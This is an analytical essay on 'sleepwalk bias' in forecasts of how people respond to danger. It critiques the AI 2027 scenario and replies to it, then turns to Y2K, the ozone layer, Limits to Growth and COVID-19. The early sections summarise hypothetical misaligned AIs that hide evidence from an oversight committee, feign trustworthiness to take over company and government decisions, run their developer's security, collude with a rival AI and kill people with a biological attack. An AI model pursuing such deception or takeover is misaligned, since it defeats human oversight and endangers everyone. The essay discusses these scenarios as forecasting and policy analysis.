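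The actors become much more passive after the vote. Congress issues subpoenas in October, but no law follows, and by December its most powerful members have access to Agent-5 as an adviser. The foreign governments that demanded a pause take no further significant action. Most Americans support negotiations with China in November, yet the national mood over the holidays is one of "incredible optimism". Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this December was probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

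AI 2027 explains the change mainly by Agent-5's political skill. Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the Oversight Committee and makes sure that none appears. The economy is also booming, and people have begun to discount warnings about AI because earlier ones did not come true. One of the scenario's authors told Lawfare that the misalignment becomes truly apparent only when the AIs are already in charge. People who can't see a danger are not unresponsive, so the explanation works well for 2028 and 2029.

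Agent-5's persuasiveness is a weaker explanation for why Congress and the public lose interest in the last weeks of 2027. The public has just learned of a secret AI that its developers suspect of working against them. OpenBrain does not start using Agent-5 until November, so Agent-5 has only a few weeks to calm a national scandal. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems doubtful, because ordinary lobbyists can delay a law but can rarely make Congress and the public lose interest in a scandal so quickly. The charge of sleepwalk bias is most convincing for this part of *AI 2027*.

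Agent-4 itself avoids giving people a warning shot because it thinks they would respond to one. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, explained Agent-4's strategy in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research. If Agent-4 escaped, it would have far fewer computer chips than the companies, and the more it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice and rally others against it. If it stays inside OpenBrain and appears trustworthy, it can gradually take over the company's decisions and then the government's.

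### How the authors chose the reactions

Kokotajlo and colleagues have a better defence against the charge of sleepwalk bias than most scenario writers. They drew on about 25 wargames and on comments from more than 100 people. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to write what they thought was most likely on major questions, including how far the government would get involved. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending, and that they wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible, then added the slowdown.

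In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months' lead over China, so it can't test the new approach thoroughly, but it happens to work. Lifland said the authors spent some time trying to write a version in which the world would be safe even if the problem took longer than two or three months to solve. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because such a version required too much cooperation between governments. Their pessimism about governments is therefore a considered judgement, though it may be wrong. The longer delay in *AI 2040* depends on the United States and China agreeing to a verified ban on runaway AI progress, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) explains.

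Lifland also described a problem that affects anyone who writes a scenario month by month. Suppose some dramatic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. The likeliest outcome in any given month is that it doesn't happen, so a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it. Yet over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is:

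1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60

With five independent events of this kind, the chance that at least one occurs is about 99 percent, but the chance that none occurs in any given month is still 86 percent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more such surprises.

This matters for sleepwalk bias because many strong reactions are sudden and individually unlikely. A government might ban large training runs after an accident, a court might halt a project, or a company's staff might walk out. A writer who reasonably leaves out each of these can still end up with a world that is much too calm. The same method leaves out unlikely events that would make things worse, such as a war over Taiwan, so correcting it would not necessarily make the story more hopeful.

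The scenario also extends one company's early lead without fully allowing for how rivals would respond. When its authors began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed that one company would stay ahead. By the time they were close to publishing, the race looked tighter, but changing this would have meant rewriting much of the story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely and that the authors could probably have foreseen it. OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using more computing power before its competitors did, so it was likely to shrink once they bought more too.

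A closer race could help or hurt. Lifland notes that several companies could check one another's power and use their AIs to watch for other AIs that had escaped human control. But they would be racing one another as well as China. The government might also choose a favourite, and that company could then crush even competitors whose AIs were almost as good.

Barnett's more hopeful forecast depends on a slower timetable, in which AI improves noticeably over years and people have time to study its failures and adjust their rules. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, he put the chance at 60 to 90 percent that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Rules passed by Congress in 2034 would fit his forecast but come seven years too late in the scenario of *AI 2027*. The two forecasts differ on speed and secrecy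 at least as much as on whether governments care.

### Why does nobody else get stronger?

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a different criticism in *My response to AI 2027*. He objected that in the scenario's "race" ending, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He did not try to settle when superhuman AI will arrive or whether it will be dangerous by default.

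Buterin argues that this conflicts with the scenario's own assumptions. By 2029 its world has cures for cancer and ageing, and a way to upload minds to computers. In 2030 the leading AI, by then called Consensus-1, kills almost everyone with a biological attack. He asks why people with such advanced medicine have no better protection against disease than we have now. He accepts that many of the defences he proposes would be unrealistic on a short timetable in today's world, but argues that *AI 2027* assumes far more advanced technology.

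His examples begin with measures that already exist or are under development. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can reduce the spread of airborne disease. Automatic tests could tell people within hours that they are infected, and monitoring of the air could detect unfamiliar viruses. Researchers could also find ways to strengthen people's immune systems in general. Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid warnings by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5:

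4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimates that the three protections together would cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. For measles, that is true only near the top of his range. Without any protection, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others on average, and an outbreak shrinks only if that number falls below 1. Dividing it by 18 gives 0.67 to 1, but dividing it by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would still spread. The calculation also assumes that nearly everyone has all three protections and that their effects multiply. Buterin's figures are guesses meant to show that large improvements are possible, and they do, but they don't establish that the defences would be enough.

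He doesn't need the defences to be perfect. Consensus-1 already holds great power in 2030, so it has a lot to lose from a failed attack. Suppose living alongside people gives it 90 percent of what it would get from having the world to itself, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. Even partial defences could bring the chance below that level. Consensus-1 could respond by waiting or quietly weakening the defences, and it does wait unusually long before it attacks. Such defences may therefore delay an attack without removing the danger.

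Buterin makes similar arguments about computer security and persuasion. He expects security to favour defenders in the long run, because developers with good AI tools could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He admits this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts. Part of his evidence is a graph of falling error rates compiled by an AI research tool, which is weak support for such an important claim. He proposes countering persuasion by giving people their own AI assistants to warn them of manipulation. Universal adoption would be difficult in the time available, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers, whose decisions matter most.

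### Whose AI would run the defences?

The time it takes to build defences is a more convincing reply to Buterin for 2028 than for 2030. In *AI 2027*, new drugs still move slowly through the American approval process in 2028, even though it is faster than ever before. But by the end of that year, factories in the United States and China are making a million robots a month. Even without further growth, they would make 18 million in the next year and a half. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in people's buildings.

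But DeepCent's AI, the second strongest, realises in early 2028 what Agent-5 is doing and agrees to work with it against humanity. In 2029 the two governments replace both systems with Consensus-1, believing it will serve everyone. After that, no independent AI remains to build the defences or check that they work. OpenBrain has depended on its own AI for protection since 2027, when it put Agent-4 in charge of its computer security.

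Buterin acknowledges that large-scale defence works only under three conditions. Local authorities or AIs that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack and disable all their defences, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. The race ending violates at least the first and third. His critique therefore doesn't show that people could have saved themselves in 2030, but it does raise the question of why they had let one AI take control of their defences.

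Part of the answer depends on whether different companies' AIs would all become misaligned, which might happen if the companies used similar training methods. Lifland told AXRP that he was quite uncertain about this. He thought several misaligned AIs could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were. If even one strong AI stayed aligned, Buterin's defences would become much more realistic.

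The disagreement affects which policies Buterin supports. He still favours alignment research, transparency rules for AI companies, and slowing the development of superintelligence. But he thinks it is dangerous to help one well-meaning company or country get far ahead, because nobody could resist its AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He would rather spread AI capabilities widely enough to maintain a balance of power. He also calls his arguments speculative and warns against treating them as near-certainties.

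### Would a rival state allow it?

Rival states might also stop a dangerous project by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027*. A country that gained sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage its project before it succeeded. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing datacentres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If every major power expects sabotage, none has much to gain from a sudden bid for dominance.

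The states in *AI 2027* consider most of these options. The United States launches cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2, but the attacks do little damage because China has already isolated its main datacentre from outside networks. American planners prepare strikes on Chinese datacentres, and Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips, but neither government uses force.

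China's restraint is hard to explain. By November 2027 its leader understands that American AI could soon bring down his government, and he has evidence that the AI may be misaligned. He offers a treaty, and when the American president turns it down, China keeps trying to catch up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect China to make at least a serious attempt at sabotage.

Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that China has no good way to stop OpenBrain. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off new chips, but OpenBrain already has enough to finish its work within weeks. A strike on American soil could start a nuclear war. China's leaders might also have little idea how close OpenBrain is, since American investigators caught their last spy in August. But the whole world learned about Agent-4 from the October leak, so ignorance can't fully explain China's inaction.

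Deterrence also works better against slow projects than fast ones. A state has to detect the danger, decide that attacking is worth the risk of war, and attack before the other side's AI can defend against it. In *AI 2027*, only about three months separate Agent-4 from superintelligence. If the same progress took three years, rivals would have many more chances to intervene, and the leading country would have more reason to negotiate.

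Adding sabotage to the story would make China more responsive, but it would not necessarily make the world safer. An attack on a datacentre could delay a misaligned AI, or it could start a war and lead both governments to hand more of their military to AI.

### Scenarios that are passive by design

Some authors keep an actor passive on purpose. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the British Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, describes five possible futures. None of them accounts for any policy intervention by the UK government, so they serve as a no-policy baseline for Britain. The office says the scenarios are not predictions and does not estimate how likely each one is.

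The method began with a set of scenarios the office developed in 2023. With the help of more than 70 experts, its staff chose five major uncertainties about AI, such as how capable it would become and how well countries would cooperate. They defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the internally inconsistent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office made the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and rewrote all the scenarios.

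AI progress slows in two of the new scenarios, *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*. It continues in *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, and accelerates sharply in *Take-Off*, which resembles *AI 2027*. The United States controls the leading systems, China is close behind, and the race between them pushes safety aside. AI systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical infrastructure and other important systems.

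Only the UK government stands still in these futures. In *Slow Burn*, populist parties campaign against AI, organisations limit what it may do on its own, and governments restrict trade in the materials and equipment needed to build it. In *Augmented Growth*, allied countries agree on international safety standards. The office does not assume that the world will sleepwalk, since it includes the choices of many other actors.

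Leaving out a single government is hard. Britain would presumably be one of the allies that agree on safety standards in *Augmented Growth*, but joining such an agreement is itself a policy. As with budget baselines, someone also has to decide what counts as no change, for instance whether that includes growth in the AI Security Institute's budget and powers as AI improves.

Despite these problems, officials can use the scenarios to test policies without knowing which future is more likely. Suppose the government is considering a retraining programme for junior office workers. In *Slow Burn*, AI mostly affects junior and routine jobs, so a modest programme might be enough. In *Transformation Economy*, AI displaces a large share of workers across all kinds of mental work, and much of the profit goes abroad. The same programme would be far too small, and Britain might struggle to raise enough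 tax to expand it.

One of the office's conclusions is that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm "without government intervention". Readers who overlook that condition could easily mistake the warning for a forecast.

Other authors assume a bad outcome and work backwards. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and to consider what could have led to that. Because the question assumes a disaster, any answer has to include people who failed to prevent it. The exercise can help planners find weak points, but the number of passive or incompetent actors in it is not evidence of how common they would be in reality.

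## Do averted disasters show that the bias is real?

Schubert's post relied on disasters that never happened. Such a case supports the claim of sleepwalk bias only if the danger was real, people's actions removed it, and forecasters had expected people to do less. The last condition matters because forecasters who expected people to prevent the disaster made no error.

### Y2K

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they would treat the year as 1900. By 1997 a grocer in Michigan was already suing the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and rewriting faulty code, and only scattered failures followed when the date came. One of the worst was in Sheffield, where hospital software miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women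 wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Some people who knew about the repairs had still forecast much worse than what happened. The economist Ed Yardeni, then at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent. This was an overall probability, not a warning about what would happen if nobody fixed the code, so it can show sleepwalk bias.

But Yardeni may have overestimated the damage that unrepaired code would do, rather than underestimated the programmers. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less, yet had few serious failures, which suggests that the danger was smaller than many people feared. The comparison doesn't show that the repairs were pointless, because those countries depended less on old custom-built software and could use corrected products from foreign suppliers. Only underestimating the programmers would be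 sleepwalk bias, and the New Year would have been quiet in either case.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They first agreed to halve CFC production, then to end it almost completely.

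The ozone layer is a much clearer case of action making the difference. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

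Although people did prevent a disaster in the case of the ozone layer, it is therefore poor evidence that forecasters expected them not to. Molina and Rowland were warning about what continued emissions would do. Newman's team built its simulation as a no-policy baseline after the treaty had worked. Evidence of sleepwalk bias would have to come from people who said around 1980 that governments would never agree to give up CFCs. Some people probably did say so, but nobody cites the ozone case because of their predictions.

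### Did Malthus predict famine?

Forecasts that resources will run out go back much further. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. The newsletter Roots of Progress stresses that he thought people could avoid catastrophe by marrying later and abstaining from sex, and that otherwise famine, plague or war would limit the population. On this reading, Malthus was giving a warning, which the world's escape from famine does not refute.

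In *Limits of Limits to Growth*, More reads Malthus as a fatalist and quotes him calling the tendency of population to outgrow its food supply "one of the general laws of animated nature". The quotation doesn't prove that he was one, because people can resist a tendency even if it never goes away. But Malthus doubted that most people would show enough restraint, and to that extent he was forecasting their behaviour.

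Malthus missed two responses. Farmers raised their yields far more than he thought possible, and families later chose to have fewer children, largely by using contraception, which he condemned. His mistake looks more like Deutsch's problem of undiscovered solutions than like underestimating people's willingness to act.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a better test because the team wrote their assumptions into a computer model. The model, called World3, linked population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) describes the model's "standard run", which assumed no major change in the physical, economic and social relationships that had governed the world until then. In that run, industry grew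 exponentially until resources became scarce. Food and medical services then declined, the death rate rose, and population collapsed before 2100.

The main conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* applied only if growth trends continued unchanged. But the MIT team also reported that even its most optimistic assumptions about technology did not postpone the collapse beyond 2100. That goes further than a warning about inaction, because it means that technological responses would fail too.

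In 1973, thirteen researchers at the University of Sussex criticized World3 in a book known outside Britain as *Models of Doom*. One of them, Marie Jahoda, objected that the model left out the "purposeful adaptive processes" that go on all the time in politics, society and technology. Schubert named this kind of omission sleepwalk bias in 2016.

The Sussex team then changed the model's assumptions and ran it again. Julien and Freeman (1974) explain in *Malthus in, Malthus out?* that improving one part of the model only moved the crisis elsewhere. New sources of energy, for example, stimulated industry, which caused more pollution and deaths. So the team changed several parts at once, assuming that people would use the oceans' resources, make goods last longer, recycle more, control pollution better and grow more food. In that run, population kept growing until at least 2150. Christopher Freeman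 concluded that adding continuous technical progress throughout the model "has the effect of indefinitely postponing the catastrophes which the model otherwise predicts", as MacNeil (2025) reports in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*.

A simple calculation shows why *continuous* progress matters so much. Suppose the world has enough of some mineral to last 250 years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *g*. The supply then lasts

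T = ln(1 + 250*g*) / *g*

years, or about 60 years if use grows by 4 percent a year. If recycling permanently halves the amount of mineral needed for each unit of output, the supply still lasts only 76 years. But if the amount needed falls by 3 percent every year, use grows by only 1 percent and the supply lasts 125 years. If it falls by 5 percent every year, use shrinks and the mineral never runs out.

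The MIT team treated recycling and pollution control as single steps that a user of the model could switch on in a chosen year. The team replied to the Sussex critics that exponential growth naturally becomes possible once you add "exponential technologies". It accused them of treating technical change as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force", when real technology arrives late and has side effects. Hecox adds that the critics never explained why societies would notice slow-moving problems in time to correct them.

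These replies are fair. The Sussex runs show that the collapse depended on an assumption about how people would respond, but not that people would respond as Sussex assumed. Jahoda worried that *The Limits to Growth* would paralyse decision-makers whose actions might prove it wrong, and that her own team's criticism would encourage complacency.

Both teams made mistakes that we can already check. According to MacNeil, the MIT team projected a population of 7 billion by 2002, but the world had about 6.3 billion people then and did not reach 7 billion until 2010. The Sussex team thought it reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within 30 years, but fusion was still not workable half a century later. If fusion came late, they expected people to turn to oil sands, shale and coal, which would have made climate change worse. Their book set out to correct excessive pessimism, but it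 was too optimistic about fusion.

It is too early to call *The Limits to Growth* a failed forecast of doom, although people often cite it as one. In the book's standard run, population does not fall sharply until around the 2030s, so critics who dismissed it in the 1990s because no collapse had come judged it decades too soon. Jancovici, in *The limits to growth*, argues that nobody can call the book wrong before 2100.

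### Disasters that people failed to stop

A reader of *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* offered the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples. These are evidence of the reverse error only if somebody had predicted that people would act in time, and in each case somebody had.

After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, London bond prices barely moved until late July. Investors evidently expected the crisis to pass, as Balkan crises had in 1912 and 1913. Their error was the reverse of sleepwalk bias, because they expected a disaster to be averted and it wasn't. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, avoided this error when he told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable, but he was hardly a neutral forecaster, since he also wanted the war to come soon.

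The 2008 financial crisis can illustrate the error of expecting too much of the authorities or of expecting too little, depending on when the forecast was made. In 2003 the economist Robert Lucas told the American Economic Association that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved", but the authorities then failed to prevent the worst recession since the 1930s. Once the recession had begun, central banks and governments intervened on an enormous scale, and a second Great Depression did not follow. Someone who confidently predicted one in October 2008 may well have had sleepwalk bias.

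The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink. Its lifeboats had room for about 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, but only about 700 survived. Shipowners and regulators had accepted so few lifeboats partly because they expected the boats to ferry passengers to other ships nearby, as had happened when the liner *Republic* sank in 1909. Their prediction of a timely rescue failed. The *Californian* was close by, but its radio operator had gone to bed. Many people also believed the *Titanic* could not sink, but that was a mistake about the ship rather than about how people would react.

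### Why more examples would not settle it

Suppose forecasters look at 1,000 dangers and give each one a 70 percent chance of going without an adequate response. If 700 do go without one, the forecasters have no bias, but a critic could collect 300 cases in which people dealt with a danger that the forecasters had expected them to neglect. If the forecasters had instead given each danger a 70 percent chance of an adequate response, and 700 had received one, another critic could collect 300 cases in which people neglected a danger they had been expected to deal with. The historical examples show that both errors happen, but not which is more common.

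The cases people remember are also a poor sample. Most people have heard of the *Titanic*, but few could name a ship that avoided an iceberg, and this makes people look more passive than they are. The prevented disasters that people remember tend to be ones that somebody loudly predicted, such as Y2K, which makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. Nobody knows how far these two distortions cancel out.

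Successful prevention also removes the evidence that it was needed. After programmers repaired a bank's software, nobody could observe what the old version would have done on 1 January 2000. Ozone depletion is unusual because scientists understand the chemistry well enough to simulate a world without the treaty. Historians have no such model of a war that diplomats prevented.

To test for the bias properly, a researcher would have to choose a representative sample of warnings without knowing the outcomes, record what their authors expected people to do, and compare that with what people did. Nobody seems to have done this.

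### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

The closest thing to such a sample was collected to answer a different question. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined how often governments had regulated health and environmental dangers that turned out not to exist. This matters for sleepwalk bias because, if most alarms were false, people's actions would explain few of the predicted disasters that never happened.

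Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, then checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if the authorities had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

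| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false and regulators acted on it | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

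The swine flu case shows how quickly a government can react. In January 1976 a new strain of flu made 12 soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. In the other three false alarms, the authorities put warning labels on saccharin, held back approval of food irradiation, and planted extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than they feared.

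Hansen and Tickner found only four false alarms among 88 cases and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But this is not the rate for warnings in general, because they started with alarms that somebody had already disputed, most of them from a handful of books and websites. Among the 64 that they judged real, unsettled or false, the share of false alarms could eventually be anywhere from 6 to 56 percent, depending on how the unsettled cases are resolved. Their definition also leaves out the MMR scare, which was false, because no government restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

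The review's biggest gap as evidence about sleepwalk bias is that it recorded what governments did but not what anyone had expected them to do. It gives some reason to think that many disputed dangers were real, but it can't show whether forecasters underestimated the response.

The agency's earlier volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, has the opposite selection problem, because all 14 of its case studies concern warnings that the authorities failed to heed in time, including those about asbestos, fish stocks and the ozone hole. Ozone is also on Hansen and Tickner's list, because a 1994 book had dismissed it as a false alarm, but they judged the risk to be real. Most governments waited until after the hole had appeared and then agreed on a treaty that worked, so ozone can be classed as an ignored warning, an alleged overreaction or an averted disaster.

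## What did COVID-19 show about slow and strong reactions?

COVID-19 is closer to a fair test than older disasters because many people wrote down in early 2020 what they expected governments and the public to do. Within months, anyone could compare those forecasts with phone records, hospital admissions and deaths. Two essays from that year used the pandemic to predict how the world would respond to dangerous AI. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, thought institutions had wasted almost every chance to act early. Sammy Martin, who writes about AI risk, thought people had reacted far more strongly than he and many others had expected.

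### The lost month

Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* examines a common argument for optimism about AI, which is that a slow takeoff would let people learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. She uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would average about 19 percent a year over those four years, which would be hard to miss.

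Krakovna argues that COVID-19 offered the same three advantages. Governments had dealt with SARS in 2003, but those lessons did not carry over to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the new virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu". Dismissing the danger seemed more prudent than calling for early action, which looked like panic, and she expects the same with AI. She concludes that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

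In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an official investigation, reached a similar verdict on that month in its report on how the country's four governments had made their main decisions. Its chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, and summed up the response as "too little, too late". The governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus, but they relied on mistaken assurances that the UK was properly prepared for a pandemic. Whoever gave those assurances overestimated the country's ability to respond, which is the reverse of sleepwalk bias.

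The UK government advised people to limit social contact on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett thought that if the milder restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. She reported that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

That estimate comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. The model simulates how people in each region of England catch the virus, recover, enter hospital or die, and treats care homes separately. Knock and colleagues fitted it to data on deaths, hospital patients, tests and antibodies, then reran the first wave with the lockdown on a different date. Locking down a week earlier reduced deaths in the model from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 percent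 range 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down a week later raised them to 132,800.

A simpler calculation shows why one week mattered so much. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that confirmed cases in England were at first multiplying by about 1.21 a day. In a week they therefore multiplied by

1.21⁷ ≈ 3.8

If people had taken the same measures a week earlier, the epidemic would have been 3.8 times smaller when the measures began, and every later stage would have shrunk in proportion. That is a 74 percent reduction, and the full simulation by Arnold and colleagues gave the same figure, along with about 34,000 fewer deaths. Acting two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 93 percent.

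The Inquiry's executive summary overstated the certainty of its figure by saying that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected to that wording in February 2026, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. Neil Ferguson, one of the model's authors, also confirmed to the regulator that the calculation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 fewer deaths are not the effect of the mandatory order alone. Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but said the broader finding, that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, rested on all the evidence and had not changed.

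Both models have another limitation that is directly relevant to sleepwalk bias. They move a fixed sequence of behaviour changes to a new date, so nobody in them responds to the number of deaths. This matters most for the estimate of 132,800 deaths if the government had waited another week. People would have seen hospitals overflow, and many would have stayed at home without an order, so the real toll would probably have been lower than the estimate. The models may also slightly overestimate the benefit of an earlier lockdown, since people who had seen fewer deaths might have been less careful.

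### What forecasters had expected

In June 2020, Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* collected predictions that had underestimated how strongly people and governments would react to the virus. On 19 March, the economist Robin Hanson had warned governments not to expect much from copying only a few surface features of China's policy. Two months later, countries from New Zealand to Germany had brought their first outbreaks under control without China's harshest measures, such as sealing people in their flats. Government modellers had expected London to run out of intensive-care beds, but it did not. Tara Kirk Sell, an American expert on preparing for pandemics, admitted that she had had little faith that stay-at-home orders were even possible in the United States.

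These forecasters had missed what Martin called the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a Latin phrase in Terry Pratchett's novel *The Last Hero* that means "we who are about to die don't want to". According to Martin, governments and individuals have a strong short-term aversion to danger, but it does not make them plan ahead, and it fades once the threat no longer seems imminent. He had correctly predicted the lack of planning and was surprised only by how strong the late reaction was.

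In a comment on the essay, Schubert pointed out the link with sleepwalk bias, and Martin replied that the bias seemed to be the mirror image of his effect. Martin defined the effect as a gap between predictions and events, not as a law of psychology, so its size depends on whose predictions are used.

The most dramatic forecast on his list is weaker evidence than it looks. On 1 March Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. Half the world was about 3.8 billion people, so the forecast implies that 5 to 20 percent of those infected would die. Knock and colleagues put the rate in England at the start of the first wave at about 1 percent. At that rate, even 3.8 billion infections would have caused 38 million deaths, so most of the error came from overestimating how deadly the virus was, not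 from misjudging people's behaviour.

Martin acknowledges part of this. Early data suggested that 10 to 20 percent of infected people would need hospital treatment, and he later calculated that the figure for the UK was about 2.3 percent. But he argues that the overestimate can't explain mistaken predictions about how many people would catch the virus or which measures governments would take. He is right about the measures. The prediction about infections looks better now than it did in June 2020, because by early 2022 probably more than half the world had caught the virus, but by then most people had received a vaccine. The reaction mostly postponed infections, and the delay saved many lives.

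Martin was looking for mistakes, so his list can't show how common they were. He acknowledges that the forecasting site Metaculus and a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, consistently predicted fewer than 10 million deaths. Countries eventually reported about 7 million, although the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 alone. These forecasters evidently expected a strong reaction, and by the WHO's estimate they were too optimistic.

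The clearest case of sleepwalk bias comes from Britain, because a forecast of public behaviour influenced a decision there. Behavioural scientists advising the government were almost certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown well enough for it to work, but compliance was higher than they expected. Pagel, in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, describes how the government also cited "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tolerate restrictions for only so long, as a reason to delay strong measures. Hundreds of behavioural scientists objected at the time. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found a lack of accountability for such advice, which came from several overlapping teams.

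The British government thus overestimated its own preparations and underestimated its citizens. Both mistakes gave it reason to wait while cases were doubling in less than four days.

### How much people did without orders

American phone records show that most people did not wait for shutdown orders. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tracked visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. They compared places in the same commuting area but across a state or county border, where only one side was under an order. Consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the orders explained only 7 of them. People's own choices accounted for the other 53, or nearly nine-tenths of the fall.

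Customers seem to have feared infection. Customer traffic began to fall before the orders took effect, and it fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. Customers also moved from large, busy shops to smaller, quieter ones in the same industry. When states lifted their orders, business recovered only slightly. Chicago Booth, the economists' business school, reports that activity fell by 8 percent when governments imposed orders and rose by 5 percent when they repealed them.

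This design probably understates the effect of government action. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*, a study of US states, points out that people may treat a lockdown as a sign of how serious the outbreak is. People who live just outside the lockdown area get the same signal and may stay at home too. A comparison across the border misses this effect because it appears on both sides.

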